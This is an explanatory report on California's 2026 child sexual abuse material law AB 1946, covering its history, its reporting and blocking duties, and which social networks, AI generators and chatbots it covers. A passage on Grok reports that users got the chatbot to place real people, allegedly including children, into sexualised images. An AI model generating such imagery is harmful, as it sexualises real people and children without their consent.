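# Child sexual abuse material reporting requirements in California's September 2026 technology laws

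## The September 2026 package and its law on child abuse imagery

AB 1946 is a California law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of minors, on social media. Platforms must give users a way to report such material, must block what qualifies, and must reply in writing to the person who reported it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 10 September 2026 together with twelve other bills on children's online safety. It rewrites rules that California adopted in 2023 through AB 1394.

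Under AB 1946, users report child sexual abuse material to platforms. A federal statute requires companies to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. AB 1946 creates no duty to report individual images, or send copies of them, to the police, a child welfare office, the state Attorney General or any other California agency.

### What the governor signed

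*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) led with two other bills, AB 1709 and SB 1119. AB 1709 requires social media companies to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off. SB 1119 sets time limits and safety duties for chatbots that minors use. CalMatters also highlighted bills that make platforms liable for harm to children, revise age checks and put a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s. Lecher covered the law on abuse imagery in half a sentence, as a measure that expands what companies must do about child abuse content.

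AB 1946 had an easy passage at the end. The Assembly approved the final text on 26 August by 78 votes to none, and the bill reached the governor on 3 September. On the day of signing the Secretary of State filed it as Chapter 185 of the Statutes of 2026, which is why lawyers call the final wording the "chaptered" text. GovBuddy's *AB 1946* (2026), a bill tracker's page, reproduces that text from the official record. The act amends four sections of the Civil Code:

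- Section 3273.65 holds the definitions.
- Section 3273.66 holds the platform's duties once a user reports something.
- Section 3273.67 sets the penalties and damages.
- Section 3345.1 deals with a separate wrong, a platform's knowing facilitation of the commercial sexual exploitation of minors.

The committee analyses of the law need to be read with care because they describe earlier versions of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1946* (2026) covers the version of 6 April, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946* (2026) covers that of 21 May. The Senate amended the bill again before the final vote. The analyses are still useful for understanding the legislators' reasons. The Assembly committee started from the view that CSAM circulates on popular sites and apps with billions of daily users as well as on the "dark web", and that some of those sites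 and apps arguably help people produce it.

A second law of the same date, SB 1276 (Chapter 192), also contains a duty concerning CSAM, but it applies to certain professionals rather than platforms. CalMatters did not single out this bill in its story on the package. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1276* (2026), the law widens a crime to cover knowingly downloading, streaming or accessing matter depicting a minor engaged in sexual conduct, with some exceptions. It also widens the definition of sexual exploitation in the Child Abuse and Neglect Reporting Act to include digitally altered and AI-generated matter. That state act requires "mandated reporters", such as teachers and doctors, to tell the authorities when they suspect that a child has been abused.

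Los Angeles City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto promoted SB 1276 with Senator Susan Rubio. Her reason was that the criminal law and the reporting act defined exploitation differently, which could leave a professional unsure whether a given case called for a report.

### When AB 1946 takes effect

AB 1946 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act sets no effective date, so it follows California's default rule that a statute passed in a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period from enactment. For AB 1946, that period runs from 10 September to 9 December.

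The chaptered text of AB 1946 has no urgency clause, which would have brought the law into force at once. Such a clause needs a two-thirds vote in each house, and the act's official digest lists the bill as requiring a simple majority. The Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis also marked it as non-urgent. Platforms remain under the 2023 rules until the new year. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3273.66*, those rules require a reporting channel only for minors who appear in the material.

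### CSAM and "child pornography"

Older statutes, including federal ones, use the term "child pornography". Child-protection groups, police and a growing number of legislatures prefer "child sexual abuse material" (CSAM). "Pornography" suggests adults who agreed to perform, but a child cannot consent, and a photograph of the abuse is a record of a crime against that child. The Alligator (2026) reported that Florida changed its terminology in a law that took effect in July 2026. The same law raised the maximum sentence for creating or sending AI-generated CSAM from five years to fifteen, and applies even when the material contains no real child.

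AB 1946 keeps the terms "child pornography" and "CSAM" and gives them different meanings. "Child pornography" has its federal definition, plus certain obscene images. CSAM is broader and covers all child pornography as well as any "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable minor, whether a camera or a computer produced it. A picture can therefore be CSAM in a California user report even if it falls outside the federal definition of child pornography.

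### NCMEC, hashes and what matching can find

Congress chartered NCMEC, which Tech Policy Press describes as an organization that facilitates reports of online child abuse. Companies and members of the public file reports through its CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes them to the police. NCMEC also maintains a hashing-based database that online services use to find and remove known abuse images.

AB 1946 defines a hash as "a unique, fixed-length alphanumeric value generated from the contents of an image". For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function that works on any digital content, turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the "h" changes the whole string, which then begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the input. A platform can therefore hold a list of hashes of images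 that analysts have already identified as CSAM, compute the hash of each new upload, and compare. No employee has to look at the upload, and the platform doesn't have to keep a library of illegal pictures.

Suppose a photograph is on the list. If someone uploads an exact copy under a new file name, the hashes match, because the name is not part of the contents. If someone crops the picture or an app compresses it, the contents change slightly, but the SHA-256 hash changes completely and the comparison finds no match.

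Engineers get round this with perceptual hashes, the best known being Microsoft's PhotoDNA. These summarise what a picture looks like, so a resized or compressed copy gets nearly the same value as the original. They occasionally match an innocent picture by mistake, and heavy editing can still prevent a match.

(The word "unique" in the statute suits SHA-256 better than PhotoDNA, which works precisely because near-copies get near-identical values. It would be odd to read the definition as shutting out the tools that platforms commonly use, but the drafting is loose.)

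Neither technique finds an image that nobody has listed yet, such as a newly taken photograph. A livestream cannot be matched until someone has recorded it and an analyst has identified the recording.

Generative AI adds a large new supply of images that are not in any hash database. An image generator can create a picture from a written description or alter an existing photograph, and each result has a new hash. Some of these pictures show a child who does not exist, while others put a real, recognisable child into a scene that never happened, sometimes using only an ordinary photograph. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1276* (2026) names AI and livestreaming as technologies that have made abuse content easier to obtain and spread, and harder for the police to deal with. Hash matching misses an AI-generated image when it first appears, but once an analyst has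 listed it, copies are as easy to match as those of any other image.

User reports matter most for images that hash databases miss, because a person can still recognise them. AB 1946 therefore requires a person to review a reported image if it matches no known hash and the platform has not already blocked it.

### Three flows that are easy to confuse

Three legal routes lead from an image on a platform to some kind of action, and news stories often run them together.

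| Who starts it | Who receives it | Source of the duty | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who lives in California | The social media platform | State law: the Civil Code as AB 1946 amends it | The platform reviews the material, blocks it if it qualifies, and answers the user |
| A provider, meaning a company that federal law obliges to report | NCMEC, through the CyberTipline | Federal law: 18 U.S.C. 2258A | NCMEC passes the report to the police |
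| The person in the image, or someone acting for that person | The platform | Federal law: the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 | The platform removes the image within 48 hours of a valid request |

A single case can trigger all three. For example, a 16-year-old in Fresno might learn that a "digital forgery" of her is circulating on a social media platform. The statute uses this term for an intimate image of an identifiable person that software made or altered and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. A friend in California who has seen the post can report it under AB 1946, even though the friend isn't in the image. The platform then has to deal with the image and tell the friend what it did. None of this is automatically sent to NCMEC.

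If the platform reviews the image and finds that it appears to meet the federal definition of child pornography, federal law requires it to file a CyberTipline report. It would have to file the same report if its own staff had found the image without a user complaint. The girl, or a parent acting for her, can also send the platform a removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. That request gets the picture taken down but does not by itself inform anyone outside the company. State law, like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, generally gives a platform 48 hours to block reported CSAM, so the deadline on a notice does not reliably show which law the notice invokes.

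In AB 1946, "Take It Down" means NCMEC's service of that name, which is older than the federal Take It Down Act and separate from it. A young person uses the service to create a hash of an image on their own device, and NCMEC shares the hash but not the image with platforms that have signed up.

SB 1276 concerns a fourth reporting route, through mandated reporters such as school counsellors. If the girl in Fresno confides in a school counsellor and the forgery shows sexual conduct as the Penal Code defines it, the counsellor may have to notify the police or the county welfare department. This is the only one of the four routes that leads directly to a California agency, and it depends on what a professional learns at work, not on how a platform handles user reports.

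AB 1946 directs one kind of document to the state: a platform's audits of its own design and algorithms. A platform that conducts these audits at least twice a year and submits them to the Attorney General can use them as part of its defence against a claim that it knowingly facilitated commercial sexual exploitation. The audits are confidential and cover how the product works, not particular images. A platform that does not want the defence need not submit them. The Attorney General and local public lawyers can also sue a company that neglects its duties to users who report images. But AB 1946 gives them no running record of those reports, so they would most likely learn of a failure from a user who reported an image and never heard back.

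## The 2023 law and how it was rewritten

AB 1394 gave young people a legal way to get sexual images of themselves removed from social media. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Heath Flora carried the bill. *The California Bill to Combat Online Child Abuse* (Perrino, 2023) reported that it passed both chambers unanimously and drew little attention, despite industry pushback and late amendments. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, and within four months legislators were holding hearings on a bill to fix it.

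### How AB 1394 worked

A platform had to give users who lived in California a "reasonably accessible" way to report CSAM, but only people who appeared in the material as identifiable minors could use it. A parent, a teacher or a friend had no such right. (The definition of "identifiable minor" came from a federal statute and turned on a person's age at the time of the image, so adults could report pictures from their childhood.)

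If a 15-year-old in Oakland reported a picture of herself at noon on 1 March 2025, the platform had 36 hours, until the end of 2 March, to confirm in writing that it had received the report. It then owed her a written update every seven days until it reached a decision. By 31 March, 30 days after the report, it had to permanently block the picture if there was a reasonable basis to believe it was CSAM, make reasonable efforts to remove other copies, and tell her the result in writing. If events beyond its reasonable control caused a delay, the platform had to notify her and had until 30 April, 60 days after the report, to finish. She could choose how the platform contacted her, such as by text message, as long as the platform did not control the channel, which ruled out notifications in its own app.

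AB 1394 gave platforms 30 days to block a reported picture as well as to complete the paperwork. It set no earlier deadline for taking the picture down, so under this law the picture could stay up for a month while the platform considered the report.

A platform that failed to meet these duties could owe the reporting user actual losses plus up to $250,000 per violation in statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss. The text gave public prosecutors no express role. A separate part of AB 1394 made platforms liable for $1 million to $4 million per act of commercial sexual exploitation that they knowingly facilitated. One way to prove that knowledge was to show that users had reported the material through the mechanism for four consecutive months.

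### What critics said went wrong

In a June 2026 analysis, which CalMatters reproduces on its page about AB 1946, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee made several criticisms of AB 1394 that rest on the law's text alone. Platforms did not have to accept reports from anyone but survivors, who often do not know that pictures of them are circulating and may not have access to every platform where the pictures appear. The law set no standard for how closely a platform had to examine the reports it received, and it did not say that public prosecutors could enforce it. A platform could also escape liability for exploitation by auditing itself, fixing the risks it found and sending the results to its own board, without any outsider checking the work.

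Other critics said that platforms were breaking or dodging the law. The most detailed evidence is in the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Child Cruelty by Design* (2025). The institute, a research and advocacy centre at the University of San Diego School of Law, later became the outside sponsor of AB 1946. It tested the reporting tools in the mobile apps of Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok. Filing a report often took five to seven clicks or more, through several menus with vague labels. Platforms used words such as "nudes" where the institute wanted more precise terms, and some text boxes limited how much a child could write. None of the tools clearly told users about their rights under California law. The institute concluded that all four platforms had failed to provide an accessible reporting mechanism, although the Legislature had given them an extra year to prepare at their request.

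The test is good evidence that the tools were awkward to use in 2025, but weaker evidence that they were unlawful, because AB 1394 did not define "reasonably accessible", limit the number of steps or expressly require a notice of rights. Counting clicks also cannot establish the institute's conclusion that the companies deliberately put profit ahead of protection.

The institute cited litigation against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, as evidence of motive. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Support and Sponsorship of AB 1946 (Wicks and Krell)* (2026), a letter to two Senate committees, begins with the claim that 99% of people who tried to report sexual exploitation to Meta never got through. The footnote does not support this claim. It cites a brief that plaintiffs filed in federal court in November 2025, which relies on testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety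 and well-being at Instagram. According to the passage, only 1% of people who had "bad experiences" on Instagram finished sending feedback through the reporting tool. Many of the other 99% may never have opened the tool, and the quoted words do not limit the figure to sexual exploitation or to reports under AB 1394.

According to lawyers suing Meta, Jayakumar also testified that when she was new in the job, she was surprised to learn that Instagram had no in-app tool for reporting child exploitation imagery. She said she was told that building one would be too much work and that Meta would then have to review the reports. Her account describes Instagram when she started and does not show how it responded to the 2023 law.

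The California District Attorneys Association wrote that companies had found loopholes and could ignore requests "with impunity". Its only example was the rule of four consecutive months, which it said let a company leave an image up for at least that long before trying to remove it. This misreads AB 1394, which used the four months to help decide when a platform counted as knowing about commercial sexual exploitation and set a separate 30-day limit for blocking reported CSAM. The association has a better case against the exploitation rule itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026) also objects to that rule, finding no reason to give platforms four months of the benefit of the doubt.

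AB 1946's lead authors, Wicks and Assemblymember Maggy Krell, offered less detail than either group. In a statement to the committees, they said that gaps in AB 1394 still allowed CSAM to spread and that the new bill would fill some of them. The statement included no figures or cases.

### How far anyone has measured compliance

Nobody appears to have measured how platforms handled reports under AB 1394. The Assembly's privacy committee and the two Senate policy committees do not cite the number of reports, the share that platforms confirmed within 36 hours or the average time platforms took to block material. AB 1394 did not require platforms to give the state these figures. The institute's test of four apps is the closest available evidence, but its key findings concern how hard it was to file a report rather than how platforms responded.

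The Senate analyses cite more than 500,000 CyberTipline reports in 2025 for each of Snapchat, TikTok, X, WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Companies file those reports under federal law, and a high number can mean that a company searches more thoroughly for the material. The figures show the size of the problem, but they do not measure how well companies comply with a state law about user reports.

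The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no lawsuits challenging AB 1394, and it mentioned no damages claim by a reporting user. Lawsuits might have produced better evidence.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026) also includes testimony from the Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored AB 2481. That separate law gives school leaders and licensed mental health professionals their own reporting channel from January 2026. The group wrote that nearly all the platforms covered by AB 2481 still did not appear to offer a usable channel. If true, this makes similar neglect of AB 1394 more plausible, but the committee's extract does not show how the group checked.

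### AB 1137, the first attempt at repair

Krell introduced AB 1137 in 2025. According to CalMatters' *AB 1137* (2025), the bill would have let any California user report CSAM and required platforms to run every report through hash matching. If there was no known match and the platform had not already blocked the material, a person would have had to review it. Public prosecutors could have sued for civil penalties. Platforms that wanted the defence against exploitation claims would have had to submit to third-party audits and publish the results.

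The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 13 to 0 in April 2025, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard it a week later. It then stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state, and formally died on 2 February 2026. AB 1137 never left the Assembly, although the Senate Appropriations Committee later wrote that it had stalled on the Senate committee's own list of held bills. The Assembly's privacy committee and the Senate policy committees described the bill's failure without giving a reason for it.

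AB 1946 incorporated most of AB 1137, but dropped one main provision, the public, third-party audit. It still allows self-audits, with a confidential copy sent to the Attorney General.

### From placeholder to final vote

Wicks introduced AB 1946 on 13 February 2026, eleven days after AB 1137 formally died. The first version only changed "any provision" to "a provision" in a clause about what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. Legislators often file placeholder bills like this to meet a deadline and add the substance later. A March amendment would have raised the damages for commercial sexual exploitation to between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. On 6 April Wicks dropped that increase and added the rewrite of the reporting rules.

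The Assembly's privacy committee passed the bill 14 to 1 on 16 April, and nobody voted against it after that. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, where AB 1137 had stalled, approved the new bill 11 to 0 in May, and the full Assembly passed it 75 to 0 on 26 May.

In the Senate, the privacy committee approved the bill 9 to 0 and the Judiciary Committee 13 to 0. Wicks agreed with the Judiciary Committee to two small changes, which were added to the bill on 2 July. One made clear that people who have since turned 18 can sue on their own behalf, and the other exempted the audits from public records requests. The Senate Appropriations Committee passed the bill 7 to 0 on 13 August, after estimating that enforcement would probably cost the state Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The last substantial changes came on 21 August. On 26 August the Senate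 passed the bill 39 to 0, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 78 to 0.

The table compares AB 1394 with the version that the Senate committees analysed in June and with the chaptered text.

| | AB 1394 (2023) | AB 1946, version of 21 May 2026 | AB 1946 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | A California user whom the material shows as an identifiable minor | Any California user | Any California user |
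| CSAM, besides child pornography | Obscene matter showing a minor in real or simulated sexual conduct | An intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person who is a minor or "reasonably appears to be" one | An intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person who is a minor |
| Hash matching | No duty | Every report | No duty, but the platform must tell the user whether it did so |
| Review by a person | No duty | If there is no known hash match and the material is not already blocked | Same as in May |
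| Time to block | 30 days | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| First written reply | 36 hours | 36 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular written updates | Every 7 days | Every 7 days | None |
| Final written decision | 30 days | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Limit if events beyond the platform's control cause delay | 60 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Penalties that public prosecutors can seek | None mentioned | Up to $250,000 a day | Up to $250,000 a day, with a lower tier of up to $75,000 for some first failures to reply properly |
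| Who can sue for damages | The reporting user, who had to be in the material | The depicted individual, whoever reported | The depicted individual, whoever reported |
| Reports needed to show knowledge of exploitation | Four consecutive months | One report | One report |

### Why the text changed in August

The Senate's floor analysis of 24 August, the official summary for senators before the vote, lists the amendments but does not explain them. Earlier documents show who had raised some of the same points, which suggests likely reasons for most of the changes.

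TechNet (2026), a technology trade group writing with two other business groups, warned in April that compulsory hash matching and human review might let a criminal defendant overturn a conviction by arguing that the state had ordered a warrantless search. The Senate Judiciary Committee took the risk seriously enough to suggest that Wicks keep working with the groups concerned. The August amendment removed compulsory hash matching but kept human review. The committee's concern covered both, so if the amendment was meant to remove the constitutional risk, it removed only part of it. The change may also have little practical effect, because a platform that skips hash matching will have no known match to rely on, and a person must then look at every reported image that the platform has not already blocked.

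The coalition also listed the words "reasonably appears to be" among its concerns, and the Senate Judiciary Committee saw two possible meanings. The words might cover an image that software had altered to make a real person look younger, or sexual images of adults who merely look young, which have some protection as free speech. The committee believed that California had a strong case even under the second meaning, so its analysis did not require Wicks to delete the words. Deleting them removes the dispute over what they cover. Platforms still cannot demand proof of age before they act, because they must block material whenever there is a reasonable basis to believe that it is CSAM.

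The new time limits have the best-documented origin. The May version put a 48-hour limit on the whole process, in line with the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, but kept the old weekly updates. The Senate's privacy committee pointed out that a platform could not owe weekly updates on a process it had to finish in two days, and suggested that Wicks reconcile the deadlines. The August text gives each step its own limit. That probably also explains why the limit for delayed cases rose from 5 days to 10, since an ordinary case could now take seven.

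No document explains the tiered penalties. They are more lenient toward a company whose first failure is a late or incomplete reply to a user who neither appears in the image nor is reporting for someone who does. They are stricter in that the final text expressly penalises a failure to block. The May version counted each day that "the reporting mechanism" was in violation, so a company with a working mechanism might have argued that it owed no penalty for leaving an image up.

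The August redrafting left some references to the old requirements in place. The first written reply must still describe a schedule of "regular written updates", although platforms no longer have to send any. The old limits of 36 hours and 30 days also remain in the section on damages, where meeting them is one of the conditions for a lower cap.

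## Which platforms and AI services are covered

AB 1946 applies to social media platforms as defined in section 22675 of the Business and Professions Code, which California wrote for a 2022 law on social media companies' terms of service. The definition depends on how a service lets its users interact and doesn't mention artificial intelligence. AB 1946 therefore covers an AI product only if it also works as a social network, regardless of how many images it produces.

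### The section 22675 test

The Assembly's privacy committee sets out the definition in its analysis of the bill. A service has to meet every part of it:

- It is a public or semipublic internet service or app with users in California.
- A substantial function of the service is to connect users so that they can interact socially with each other inside it. Email or direct messaging alone does not satisfy this part.
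- Users can construct a public or semipublic profile for signing in and using the service.
- Users can build a list of other users with whom they share a social connection.
- Users can create or post content that other users can see, for example on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed.

The definition sets no minimum size for a platform and does not depend on where the company is based. A hobbyist's forum with profiles, friend lists and a few hundred members has the same duties as Instagram.

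The social function must be "substantial" but need not be the main one, and the definition sets no threshold for "substantial". A running app whose members follow each other and comment on each other's routes could qualify even though people install it to track their runs. A shopping site where buyers and sellers only discuss a sale probably would not, because they are trading rather than socialising.

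AB 1946 covers only platforms where users have a profile and a list of connections. An anonymous image board, where users have neither, is therefore not covered, even though strangers can post pictures there for anyone to see.

A "social media company" is any person or entity that owns or operates a social media platform. If a company runs a social network and a separate photo editor, AB 1946 applies to the network but not to the photo editor.

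### Encrypted messages and nonprofits

AB 1946 has two exclusions of its own. One is for end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message, so the company carrying it cannot. The law excludes stand-alone messaging services that provide this encryption and "the portion of a multiservice platform" that uses it. For example, if a social network encrypts its private chats this way but not its feed, the law covers the feed but not the chats.

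AB 1946 covers unencrypted direct messages on social media platforms, because it expressly requires the reporting mechanism to accept them. Under section 22675, a service does not count as a platform merely because it carries messages, but if it qualifies for other reasons, its unencrypted messages are covered. A 13-year-old who receives CSAM in an unencrypted message on a photo-sharing network can therefore report it. If she receives the same picture through an app that only offers texting, AB 1946 does not give her a way to report it, whether or not the app encrypts messages.

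(The drafting is awkward here. AB 1946 defines "block" as removing material from public view, and a private message was never in public view. The blocking duty itself refers to material "viewable on the social media platform", which suggests that the platform must make the picture unavailable to the people in the conversation too.)

The encryption exclusion is large. The Assembly's privacy committee noted that reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline fell by 19% in 2024, and attributed almost all of the drop to Meta's adoption of end-to-end encryption. Those are companies' reports under federal law, not users' reports to platforms, but the drop indicates how much material a company may stop seeing once it encrypts its chats.

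Encryption is a better reason for not searching messages than for not accepting reports about them, because a recipient who has opened a picture could send the company a copy without weakening anyone else's encryption. Platforms may accept such reports, but AB 1946 does not require them to.

The other exclusion covers services that a 501(c)(3) organisation owns or operates. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts charities and educational bodies, among others. The encrypted messenger Signal, which belongs to such a foundation, falls outside AB 1946 on both grounds. The nonprofit exclusion depends on tax status, not on how risky a service is, so a volunteer forum that never obtained the exemption remains covered. Both exclusions also apply to the separate rule against knowingly facilitating commercial sexual exploitation.

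### How the test applies to particular services

| Service | Does AB 1946 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-sharing network | Yes | It has profiles, followers and a feed |
| Online game with chat | Sometimes | The answer depends on friend lists, visible posts or chat, and how much of the service is social |
| Cloud drive | No | People store and share files, but the drive does not connect them socially |
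| End-to-end encrypted messenger | No | AB 1946 excludes it |
| Stand-alone chatbot | No | The user talks to software, not to other users |
| Image generator with private results | No | Users do not meet or see each other's work |
| AI video app with a public feed | Probably, if users can follow each other | It then works like any other video network |
| Generator built into a social network | Yes, for material on the network | The network is a platform, whatever tool made the image |

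Games are the hardest services to classify. A chess app that opens a chat box between two opponents and closes it after the match does not meet the test, because it has no list of connections. A game in which players keep profiles, add friends and build places for others to visit probably does. Social interaction only has to be a substantial function of the game, even if people come mainly to play.

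Whether an AI app is covered may depend on whether its users can form a list of connections. Section 22675 refers to users who "create or post" content, and typing a prompt for a video that then appears in a public feed easily fits that wording. But if the feed only shows recent videos with usernames, and users cannot follow or befriend each other, the app does not meet the definition of a social media platform. An image generator could become a social media platform if its developer later adds profiles and a follow button. So could a chatbot that gains a shared feed.

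AB 1946 applies to images already on the platform. The platform must block a reported image that qualifies and make reasonable efforts to remove copies, but the law does not require it to stop its generator from making a different image of the same child.

### Grok on X

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a useful test because people can use it inside the social network X and also in a separate app. Grok's image generation and editing tools reached all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, described. Engadget's *California AG sends cease and desist to xAI over Grok's explicit deepfakes* recounts how users got Grok to put real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. (Many such pictures may not meet AB 1946's definition of CSAM, even when they show a minor.)

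California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026 over sexual images linked to its Grok chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reported allegations of thousands of sexualised images of women and children. That evening, xAI said it had limited image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026).

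Bonta sent the company a cease-and-desist letter anyway, on 16 January. His press release, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), called creating and distributing CSAM a crime and said that xAI's practices also broke California's civil laws. According to Engadget, the letter told xAI to stop creating "digitized sexually explicit material" that showed minors or people who had not consented, a demand that covered making images as well as distributing them.

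AB 1394 was in force at the time but was poorly suited to the problem. It limited who could report, gave the Attorney General no express role, and did not regulate the making of images. AB 1946 removes the first two obstacles but not the third.

Suppose that in February 2027 someone on X asks Grok to alter a photograph of a 14-year-old, and Grok publicly posts a result that meets the definition of CSAM. X has profiles, followers and a feed, so it is a social media platform. Any X user who lives in California can report the picture, and X must handle the report under AB 1946. The duty covers material "displayed, stored, or hosted" on the platform regardless of who posted it, so it applies to an image posted by a chatbot.

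Now suppose the same person makes the same image in the separate Grok app and saves it to a phone. If the app has no social network of its own, AB 1946 does not apply to it, and the girl has no right under that law to make xAI accept a report. What happens next depends on where the image goes:

- If the person posts it on X, users in California can report it to X.
- If the person sends it in an unencrypted message on a social network, the recipient can report it there.
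- If the person sends it through an encrypted messenger or shares it from a cloud drive, AB 1946 again provides no channel.

An image that someone generates inside X but never posts is a borderline case. X may have "stored" it, which would bring it within the law's wording, but usually only the person who made it can see it, and that person is unlikely to report it.

The gap in coverage between the network and the app remains even when one company owns both. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, over Grok's images. Rankin reported that the two states rely on consumer protection statutes and argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. SpaceXSI says that it tightened protections promptly once "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against those users, including by notifying the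 police. The courts have not yet tested either account. If the states are right, the harm began with the design of the generator, which a law about user reports does not regulate.

Other California laws can reach an image generator directly. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) announced AB 621, which lets victims of deepfake pornography, including minors, seek up to $250,000 per action from third parties who knowingly help to distribute it. Victims can sue only after the harm has occurred, and they must prove that the third party acted knowingly. For deepfakes on social media, an older state law requires platforms to accept reports of "sexually explicit digital identity theft", regardless of the victim's age. The Assembly's privacy committee cited this law in its work on SB 1276.

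### What other laws require

Other California laws cover some of the services that AB 1946 leaves out, as well as professionals who learn of abuse. None has AB 1946's system of user reports, blocking deadlines and written replies.

| Law | Who has the duty | Duty to report | Duty to prevent | Duty to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (2025) | Operators of companion chatbots | Yearly figures to the state on crisis referrals, but not individual images | Yes, for sexually explicit images that a chatbot produces for a known minor, until the end of 2026 | No |
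| SB 1119 (2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Summaries of safety audits to the Attorney General, but not individual images | Yes, for sexual material involving child users, from July 2027 | No |
| AB 1705 (2026) | Operators of pornographic websites | No | Yes | No fixed deadline, but the duty of care includes content already on display |
| SB 1276 (2026) | Professionals who are mandated reporters | Yes, to the authorities, under the reporting act that it amends | No | No |

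Whether AI companies must report to NCMEC is a question of federal law, which none of these statutes settles.

### Companion chatbots

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026) notes that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify, as can products sold as virtual friends. The exemptions include customer service bots, video game characters and stand-alone voice devices. An image generator that does not sustain a relationship with its user would not fit the definition.

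SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct or telling the minor to engage in such conduct. This requirement protects only minors who use the chatbot, so it does not apply when an adult asks for an image of a child. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

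SB 1119, the chatbot law that the governor signed on 10 September 2026, mostly has the same limit. Lecher reported that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and much of it concerns self-harm. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from engaging in sexual material with a child user, or from depicting "the child or another individual" in such material, including in a sexual deepfake. Only operators that let children use the chatbot must take these measures. An operator that cannot or does not determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone, so they would also cover some adults' requests. An operator that checks ages and admits only adults has no such duty under SB 1119.

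(SB 1119 borrows AB 1946's definition of "child sexual abuse material", but its two clauses on sexual content say "sexual abuse material", without the word "child". A court would probably treat this as the defined term, though the mismatch gives lawyers something to argue about.)

SB 1119 also requires the operator to let third parties report incidents "regarding a child safety risk", through a channel that is easy to confuse with the one in AB 1946. The law ties that risk to harm from a child's own use of a chatbot, so a complaint that an adult used one to make a picture of a child may not qualify. SB 1119 doesn't set a deadline for answering the report or require the operator to take an image down. By 1 January 2028, the Attorney General must set up a separate channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots.

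The two chatbot laws leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the default rule. The new measures on sexual material do not start until 1 July 2027. Between those dates, neither law specifically requires operators to keep a companion chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for a minor. Criminal law still applies, and operators may well leave their safeguards in place.

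SB 300 would have made SB 243's rule stricter by removing the words "reasonable measures" and extending the rule beyond images. Business groups objected that an operator could then be liable for a single failure despite good safeguards. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) shows that the bill went to the inactive file on 30 August and never became law. The next day the Legislature finished work on SB 1119, which deletes the SB 243 rule.

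### Pornographic websites

AB 1705, which became law on 30 September 2026, focuses on what operators do before an image appears. According to CalMatters' *AB 1705* (2026), an operator must use ordinary care to keep out content that includes a "depicted individual", a term that has a different meaning in AB 1946. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1705* (2026), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, explains that the term covers anyone who was a minor when the content was created, and adults who did not consent to the content or to its upload.

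Before uploading, a user must certify under penalty of perjury that everyone shown meets the law's criteria. In the version the committee analysed, everyone shown had to be an adult and had to have consented, and the law applied to images that software had created or substantially altered. That version also counted each day that unlawful content stayed online as a separate violation. Daily violations give an operator a strong reason to remove content quickly, but they are not the same as a 48-hour deadline after a user's report. Users can easily file false certificates, so the protection depends heavily on what courts accept as ordinary care.

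The law may cover more sites than its title suggests. The version the committee analysed defined a pornographic website as any site that lets users upload sexually explicit content for display, or solicits it from them. By that definition, a general social network that allows adult content, such as X, could have duties under both AB 1705 and AB 1946. The final law exempts private messages on dating services, an exemption that would have little purpose if the law applied only to dedicated pornography sites.

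### SB 1276 and mandated reporters

SB 1276 changes what certain professionals may have to report, but it does not add social media platforms, AI developers or anyone else to the list of mandated reporters. The Assembly's privacy committee counted nearly 50 categories of mandated reporter, including athletic coaches, police officers and social workers.

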